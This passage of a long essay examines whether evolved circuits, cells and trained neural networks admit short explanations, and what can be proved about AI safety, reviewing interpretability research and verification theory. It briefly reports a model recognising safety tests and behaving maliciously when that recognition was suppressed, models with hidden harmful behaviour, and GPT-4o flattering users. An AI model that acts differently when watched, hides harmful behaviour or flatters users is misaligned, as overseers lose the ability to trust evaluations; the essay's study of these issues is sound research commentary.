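where XOR, as in Rule 30, gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. With this target alone, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear modules. The researchers then changed the AND to an OR every 20 generations, and back again. Now the circuits developed one module for each XOR and a small part that combined the results. After each switch, a few changes to the combining part were enough, while a tangled circuit would have needed rebuilding. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes lead a population to designs from which a good solution to either goal is close by, and that these designs tend to be modular.

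The experiment gives some reason to expect understandable parts in anything that selection has shaped under varied demands. But the researchers chose goals with shared subproblems, and no such structure appeared when they changed the goals at random. The argument therefore depends on whether the varied demands on real organisms also share subproblems. Modularity may have other causes too. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that simulated networks became modular under a fixed goal if every connection carried a penalty. Understandable parts also don't guarantee shortcuts, as the microprocessor shows.

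### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used selection on a real chip and got a circuit that was much harder to understand. The chip contained logic cells that software could reconnect. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved a circuit from a block of 100 of these cells to tell a low tone from a high one, scoring each candidate by its performance on the chip itself. He gave the circuit no clock, the signal engineers normally use to keep a chip's parts in step.

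The final circuit worked, but its logic diagram was not enough to explain how. Thompson could fix many of the cells at a constant value without any effect. Some other cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. They must have affected their neighbours through physical side effects not shown in the diagram. The same design also worked less well when he moved it to another area of the chip.

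This is a warning for anyone who wants to verify an evolved system. The circuit's parts list was incomplete, as the worm's was, so even a valid proof about the logic diagram would have been wrong about the chip. But the circuit is not an example of irreducibility, because its output is easy to predict. It produces one voltage for the low tone and another for the high tone.

Thompson had selected for one fixed task on one chip, so nothing penalised a design that exploited that chip's peculiarities. He and Paul Layzell later tested candidates on several chips under different conditions, including different temperatures, and evolved a circuit that worked on all of them. Trained neural networks are also less exposed to this problem because they run on digital hardware designed to suppress such side effects. Apart from small rounding differences, their weights and the stated arithmetic determine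 what they do.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists have also tried to predict how cells behave without modelling their mechanisms. They switch genes off or turn them up in thousands of cells, measure how the activity of all the other genes changes, and train a neural network to predict the effects of changing genes or pairs of genes that nobody has tested.

So far this has worked poorly. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven beat the simple methods. Five of the seven were *foundation models*, large networks first trained on a broad collection of single-cell data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple method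 that beat the leading deep-learning models.

*Systema*, another study from 2025, found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. For a gene the models had not seen, one baseline predicted the average activity across all the altered cells in the training data, whichever gene the experimenters had altered. For a pair of genes, another baseline averaged the typical results for each gene alone.

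Later results are more mixed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites six comparisons in which foundation models failed to beat simple methods, and three newer ones that looked for measures on which the models do better. It concludes that "the jury is still out".

These failures don't show that cells are irreducible. A tie between a large network and an average doesn't show how accurate either was. The networks may have had too little data, or the average may already capture most of the change that anyone could predict from data of this kind. Neither explanation depends on how much computation a cell performs. The results do count against the hope that a large enough network will learn to predict a complex system from examples alone.

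### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made fun of this style of research long before, in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). The paper imagines biologists trying to repair a broken radio with the methods they use on cells. They obtain a large supply of identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happens. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to an aerial, which is named the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then finds a second aerial and declares that one really important. The two sides argue until someone discovers a switch that selects between the aerials, one of which receives FM and the other AM.

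None of this would repair a radio whose components are all intact but wrongly tuned. An engineer could repair it with a circuit diagram and an exact, quantitative language for what each component does. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop such a language. He dismissed the objection that cells are fundamentally different from machines, comparing it to the old belief that only living things could produce organic chemicals, which chemists disproved by synthesizing urea.

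As with Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, the failure to explain the radio reflects the limits of the method, since the radio can be explained on one sheet of paper. However, the comparison favors the view that cells have a simple explanation, because people designed the radio and drew its diagram first. Thompson's evolved circuit did a similar job to a radio's, but its diagram was of little help in explaining it. Lazebnik gave biologists a good reason not to conclude that a cell is irreducible just because removing its genes one by one has not explained it, but they still have to look for something like a circuit diagram to find out whether a cell has one. They have found part of one for the feed-forward loop and the growth of *E. coli*, but not for the separation of chromosomes in the minimal cell.

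## Evidence from reverse-engineering neural networks

Unlike biologists, researchers who reverse-engineer a trained neural network have a complete list of its parts. They can also measure every activation and repeat experiments as often as they like, so a failure to explain a network isn't due to missing data. They look for *circuits*, small sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. They have explained a few small networks almost completely, but only fragments of large models.

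### Addition on a circle

The clearest success came from a network that does arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. From its weights, they worked out the method it had learned:

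1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it represents a as sin(wa) and cos(wa), and does the same for b.
2. Its middle layers add the angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, because adding 113 brings the angle back to the same place on the circle.
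3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these values for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14 alone, the right answer for the sum 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 1, and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

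Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing components. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 nodes in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

The network first memorised its examples and then, after roughly 10,000 passes through them, quite suddenly became good at pairs it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues' account also explained this jump, because they found that the trigonometric circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. They still had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

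For several years, the same kind of analysis seemed to fail for multiplication modulo a prime. Researchers found a dense mixture of all the frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from using the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying the numbers is the same as adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. When researchers sort the network's inputs by exponent, a few clear frequencies appear, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles.

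Even good explanations of small networks have needed correction. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of how networks learn a family of operations that includes modular addition. The second team argued that the first account was incomplete, and the third found both incomplete. An explanation of one network also may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for modular addition.

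### Compact proofs

Removal tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a network works to prove facts about its accuracy on all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This would be hopeless for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has 4,699 digits.

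Each of these transformers has a single *attention head*, a component that weights every item in the input and passes on the resulting mixture. Gross and colleagues found that the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number. It grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so the largest number dominates the mixture, and the network outputs it.

The way a head mixes its inputs makes a shorter proof possible. The team proved that if such a network gives the right answer for certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right for inputs that combine them. For instance, to cover the input 10, 20, 50, 30, they only had to check inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. They shortened the proof further by analysing parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for how the parts combine. The table gives averages over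 the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 3 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also analyse parts of the network separately | About 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9%, so the shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy than the networks achieved. When a proof leaves out a detail, its guarantee has to hold even if that detail lowers accuracy as much as it possibly could. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that were better understood, meaning those whose attention weights followed the simple size rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a vague or inaccurate explanation will not yield a short proof with a tight guarantee.

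Small errors were the main obstacle. If a network contains 100 errors, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random, they usually add up to about 10, but anyone who can't show how they combine must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated four of a network's tables of weights separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour.

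Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work. Language models have many more layers where errors could build up, and apparently nobody has produced a useful proof of this kind for a language model.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Large networks present a further difficulty, because a single node often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more concepts than it has nodes by giving each concept a pattern spread over many nodes. Researchers try to separate these patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as

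x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a *feature*, and each f is the strength of that feature on a particular input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original nodes, and traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt. They checked the results by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

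When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the two paths form a feed-forward loop, the pattern Alon's group found in bacteria.

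The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers activated the features for a different final word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

Claude combined two paths to add 36 and 59 and get 95. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. This differs from both the method taught in schools and the modular network's use of angles, but when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model had to work out the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared in order to complete a citation. This suggests that some of the model's parts are reusable modules, which would make the whole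 easier to explain.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report getting "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and even for those prompts they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their method also copies the original model's attention weights without explaining them, and adds an error term for everything the features don't capture.

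### Networks built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that would be easier to understand from the start. In the sparsest ones, about 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so each node has few connections. The researchers trained the networks on Python code. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many components as they could without spoiling performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

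One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One node detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to close too few brackets after a long list, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is better evidence than a removal test because the researchers derived it from the circuit before they had seen the failure.

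Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

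*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, while those in ordinary networks cannot. Training therefore strongly affects how understandable a network is. Nobody yet knows whether developers could make a leading model understandable without giving up much of its ability.

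### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers can also read part of a large model's activity without tracing every circuit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) presented a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer at the same point in the text and at later points, then average the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

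While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. Jenner had imagined much the same experiment in 2022 and called it unrealistically optimistic.

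The lens covers only part of what the model does. It works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts with one-token names. With these patterns suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. According to the paper, much more processing takes place outside these patterns than within them. The lens gives a useful coarse description of some of the model's reasoning, but it does not explain how the model arrives at the concepts on the list.

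### What the circuits miss

A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without being the mechanism behind them. Two students who know the subject will give the same right answers, but if they also make the same unusual mistakes, they probably used the same method. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used this idea to test circuits that researchers had found in GPT-2 small. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On this task, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

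This result is serious for anyone who hopes to use circuits for safety, because they most need to predict the failures. It also affects one of the field's best-known examples, a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand and considered a good explanation.

Features have a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a replacement model matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because the error terms contain whatever the features leave out. In one experiment it describes, removing the main error terms severely disrupted the model. Researchers could partly predict the errors from the activations, and the same contexts kept producing large errors even with bigger sets of features. The errors are therefore not pure noise, and they contain some structure that a better method might find.

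### The dispute over the track record

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, they found the results disappointing, and the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott add this to a list of methods that at first looked promising:

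- *Feature visualisation* produces images that strongly activate a chosen node. Some nodes seemed to detect whiskers, for example, but many respond to several unrelated things.
- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps could not have shown what the network had learned.
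- In the language model BERT, a node seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different collection of texts, it responded to other kinds.
- DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The components they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

By May 2025, the modular addition circuit had passed stringent tests, and Lindsey and colleagues had changed Claude's answers in predictable ways. Hendrycks and Hiscott were therefore too harsh when they concluded that month that the returns from this research had been "roughly nonexistent", though their criticism is stronger if "returns" means safer products.

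In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who works in the field, concedes much of that point and thinks that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, staff noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing the model's circuits. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing to assess a model today, while investing in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.

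Potts defends the field on other grounds, arguing that studies of how networks work have led to better designs. For example, the discovery of a type of circuit called an induction head helped researchers develop new kinds of language model. Potts also responds to the claim that complex networks can't be explained, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and so should be easier to understand than living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't rule out that the networks are irreducible, since Rule 30 is also closed, deterministic and designed by a person, yet has no known shortcut.

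Many researchers have adopted more modest aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish *ambitious* interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from *pragmatic* interpretability, which looks for interventions that work without one. They warn that a search that finds no circuit for deception may have missed one, and recommend combining interpretability with other safeguards. One of those safeguards, reading a model's written reasoning, is also getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

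### Starting from the top

The study of activity patterns across many nodes, which Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to tracing circuits, is called *representation engineering*. It often uses a *steering vector*. To make a medical chatbot less likely to give in when a patient disputes good advice, researchers can write pairs of texts, one in which the speaker holds firm and one in which the speaker gives way. They record the activations for each text and calculate the average difference,

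v = average of (h₊ − h₋),

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the firm and the yielding text. While the chatbot writes an answer, they add a multiple of v to its activations. They do not need to know which circuits produce v or use it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who studied models with hidden harmful behaviour that standard tests missed, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who detected such behaviour from the models' activations. These results show that a network can have useful large-scale variables even if its individual parts make little sense.

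But Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to make them, and that nothing warns the user when they stop working. In their work on cellular automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse description only if its variables followed a rule of their own for every possible input. Nobody has shown that a steering vector meets this standard, which may be one way to understand the weakness. Researchers know that v tracks firmness in the texts they tried, but not what other conditions it depends on. Finding out might require some of the detailed work that the top-down approach was meant to avoid.

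### Irreducible or unfinished?

Nobody has a good measure of how much of a large model's behaviour researchers have explained. Lindsey and colleagues learned something on a quarter of their prompts, which doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model. Zhang's percentages come from small models and narrow tasks. The results suggest that researchers can explain almost everything about a few tiny networks and a small part of what large ones do.

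The unexplained part is weak evidence of computational irreducibility, because a mechanism that nobody understands may still have a shortcut. The studies described here also look at how a model produces its next token or a short answer, which takes a limited number of steps. To test for a shortcut, researchers could train a network that uses much less computation to imitate a model, then check whether it gives the same answers on new kinds of input, including the same mistakes. If it did, the original would have a shortcut for those inputs. If it didn't, a shortcut might still exist, because another network that uses less computation might succeed.

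The results bear more directly on whether large networks have explanations short enough to be useful. There is good evidence that much of the work of explaining them is simply unfinished. A network's method for multiplication looked unintelligible until someone chose the right tool, the errors left by current features are partly predictable, and ordinary networks share at least one weakness that researchers found by studying a readable circuit. But small errors with no apparent structure ruined some of the compact proofs even for a one-layer network, and circuits for harder tasks remain tangled even in networks designed to avoid this. Large models may well contain both undiscovered mechanisms and details with no short explanation, but nobody can yet estimate the proportions.

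Researchers could learn more by tracking how much of a model's behaviour their explanations predict, particularly its mistakes on new inputs. If the unexplained share kept falling as methods improved, while the explanations stayed fairly short, that would suggest that more work could explain the rest. AI agents may soon make this practical by doing much of the work, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines their use for explaining circuits. If progress stopped and the remainder looked random, that would support the sceptics, but not decisively, because a very short rule can produce output that looks random, as Rule 30 does in its centre column.

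A better test would show whether a failure to explain a network comes from the methods or from the network itself. Researchers could build known circuits into networks of increasing size and see whether their methods recover them. If the methods found nearly all the planted circuits in a large network but explained little of an ordinary trained network of the same size, the ordinary network would probably lack simple circuits of that kind. If the methods missed the planted circuits as well, we would learn almost nothing from their failure on ordinary networks. Barez and colleagues suggest evaluating interpretability methods on tasks with known circuits, but say that the field still has no widely accepted standard for doing so.

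## What can be proved about an irreducible system

The consequence claim, that nobody can verify the safety of an irreducible or complex system, is false as a general rule, because many proofs about a system don't require predicting its *trajectory*, the full sequence of states it passes through. For example, nobody knows a shortcut to the centre column of Rule 30, but the edges of the pattern are easy to predict. Of the three cells above a new left-edge cell, the left and centre ones are white and the right one is the old edge cell. If the old edge cell is black, the rule gives 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, so the new one is black too. On the right-hand side, the old edge cell is the left one of the three, and the rule gives 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. The pattern starts from a single black cell, so by induction both edge cells are black at every step, including steps that no computer will ever reach.

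This statement about the edges is an invariant. We prove it by showing that it holds at the start and that no step can break it, so the length of the proof does not depend on how long the system runs. Wilson had proofs like this in mind when he told Loosemore that designers need only show that an AI's targets stay within a certain region.

Other facts about Rule 30 are much harder to prove. Suppose an alarm sounds if the centre column ever contains 100 black cells in a row. If the column behaves like coin tosses, the alarm will eventually sound, after about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps on average. Apparently nobody has proved that it will or that it won't, and running the rule would not help, because the longest run in a billion coin tosses is usually only about 30. Facts about the edge are easy to prove because each edge cell depends only on the previous one and on cells that are certainly white, whereas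 a run in the centre depends on the whole pattern. Irreducibility is therefore an obstacle to proof when a property depends on the details of the trajectory, and the consequence claim is more plausible if the safety of an AI system is such a property.

### Easy to run, hard to verify

A system can also be easy to run and hard to verify, because running it involves one input and verification covers all possible inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of small networks that show this. Each network encodes a 3-SAT problem, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

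One node is enough to test one clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a node for the clause above can compute

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if all three parts of the clause fail and 0 otherwise. The network can then subtract the results for all the clauses from 1, so that its output reaches 1 only if no clause fails. A second output rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no permitted input makes the first output reach 1 is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

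The largest of these puzzles have 100 variables, and their networks have at most 700 nodes in the middle layer. A laptop can run such a network almost instantly, but the network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, so no verifier can be fast on every network unless P equals NP.

That result concerns the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 puzzles, half of which had no solution. These networks also compute each answer in a single short pass, so they have no long trajectory. Verifying them is hard for reasons unrelated to irreducibility, so proving that capable AI systems are reducible would not make those systems easy to verify.

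### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine for every program whether it is safe, because safety is a property of what programs compute and only some programs have it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs a certain launch code. Given any program p and input w, a programmer could write a new program that runs p on w, ignores the result and then outputs the code. The new program outputs the code only if p stops on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

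The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Many compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) already do something similar. They reject any program that might mix up text and numbers, including some that never would. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

Engineers can also require programs to take a form that makes the proof easy, as with the chess program whose last step rejects illegal moves. To add such a step, they must be able to write a list of permitted outputs. If a safe program is one whose outputs are all on the list, the step doesn't change what a safe program outputs, and it makes the proof of safety very short. Engineers who accept only programs with this step therefore give up no safe behaviour, although they still have no general way to tell which of the original programs were safe.

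### Programs built to be proved

The best-known example of a large proof about software is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The proofs run to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Researchers wrote them in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. The proofs show, in stages, that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that later proofs cover confidentiality and integrity, which means that programs cannot read or change data without permission.

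The original team finished the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. Roughly half went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team had designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, the kernel ignores interruptions from other devices most of the time it is running, which greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of events.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. The main theorem is that if CompCert translates a valid program without reporting an error, the machine code does only what the source code allows. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers on huge numbers of random programs and found errors in every compiler. CompCert's errors were all in parts that the proof did not cover, and about six processor-years of testing found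 no wrong translations by the proved parts.

These theorems cover programs whose results nobody can predict. If someone uses CompCert to compile a program that runs Rule 30, CompCert's theorem guarantees that the machine code will print the right cells, but it doesn't help anyone predict them. seL4's proofs hold whatever the other programs on the computer are calculating. An irreducible process can therefore run inside a system with strong guarantees, and some of those guarantees can be about the process itself.

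Both proofs depend on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program work out another's protected data from small differences in timing. A proof about C code does not cover such leaks, so, as with Thompson's evolved circuit, a valid proof about the design may not hold for the device.

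The seL4 and CompCert developers knew why each part of their programs was supposed to work, and the proofs set out those reasons in full. People who train a neural network usually have no such reasons to write down, and this is a much greater obstacle to verifying current AI than Rice's theorem.

### A trusted system that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a limit that applies even to systems that may answer "don't know". They define three properties:

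- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They show that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always gives a reply, and a program G runs A on the question "Will G stop?" If A replies "yes", G runs forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once. An accurate system can't reply "yes" or "no", because either reply would be false. So A must reply "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G stops, so people can solve a problem that A cannot.

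Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also give a time-limited version. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust A can prove, in a few lines, will not stop within T steps, but A must run for nearly T steps to reach the same answer.

The theorem is correct, but it defines human-level reasoning so strictly that a single failure disqualifies a system, even on a problem built from the system's own code. People would fail the same test. If scientists could simulate Alice, a person who never errs, they could write a program that runs forever if Alice says it will stop, and otherwise stops. Her friends, who trust her, could prove that it stops, but she could never say so. The friends' advantage is an extra premise, that Alice is accurate, rather than better logic. She could prove just as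 easily that the program stops if that premise is true.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". The theorem therefore does not rule out an accurate, trusted system that matches an educated adult on ordinary tests. The only failures it guarantees are cases where the system answers "don't know", which is often the safe answer.

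### Self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita reaches the much broader conclusion that a certificate of safety can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes. The central theorem applies Rice's theorem to updates. If an update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged.

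This theorem is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion about individual systems. It rules out a method that works for every starting program, whereas a developer needs a proof for only one. For example, suppose that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 7, and that each update adds 2 to every answer. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, because it turns a program that always answers 5 into one that always answers 7. But if the starting program always answers 0, its successors answer 2, 4, 6 and so on. The system never stops changing, but every version is safe because its answer is even.

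The paper's argument about systems that do not change has a similar gap. Real computers are finite, so in principle an exhaustive search could settle any question about one of them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines, but nobody needs to certify them all at once. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that searching even one finite system can be hopeless, as in chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. That is a good argument against exhaustive search, but we can prove that a chess program plays only legal moves without searching every position.

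Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted updates, though this would limit its ability to improve itself. This is more useful than the paper's main result because it replaces an impossibility with a trade-off. Nobody has measured how much such a restriction would limit self-improvement.

### The "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe, highly capable AI is impossible for five mathematical reasons. The reason most relevant to verification is a theorem that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input. In a coNP problem, a single example can show that the answer is "no", such as an input that leads to harm in this case. The complete problems are the hardest of this type, and no known method solves all of them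 quickly.

To prove the theorem, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs a policy that behaves safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2ᵐ cases. The difficulty is essentially the same as with the networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles. The proof is correct, but it shows only that some policies are hard to check. Yao goes further in the summary, warning that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe. Chip designers also face a coNP-complete problem when they check that two circuits always give the same output, but their software routinely solves large cases.

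The theorem also covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, a range that shrinks as systems become more complex. Since 2⁻³⁰ is about one in a billion, the theorem does not apply to that tolerance once there are 30 or more variables. With 100 variables, it covers only tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰. Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, but these figures contradict Yao's claim that this rate lies within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

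According to another of Yao's theorems, networks that are safe by a fixed margin have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof fails. It treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights, so a network with more than the required margin stays safe under any sufficiently small change to its weights. Such networks therefore fill a region with nonzero volume. The proof instead relies on the contrary claim that an arbitrarily small change can always make a network unsafe. A network with a single weight w is a counterexample. If it multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by w, and counts as safe when its output never exceeds 0.9, then it is safe for every w up to 0.9.

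Yao's own experiment, which used a different measure of safety, also found some safe policies by chance. Of 50,000 random policies, 0.372% had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. This suggests safe policies may be rare, but their rarity alone does not show that they are hard to find, because training is not a random search.

Young (2025) announces the related result that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. In response, Young develops physical limits on a system that hold regardless of its software's state.

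### How engineers verify a neural network

Most network verifiers use *bound propagation*, which follows whole ranges of inputs through the layers instead of trying inputs one at a time. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two nodes, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output y = a + b. The specification is that y must never exceed 1.5.

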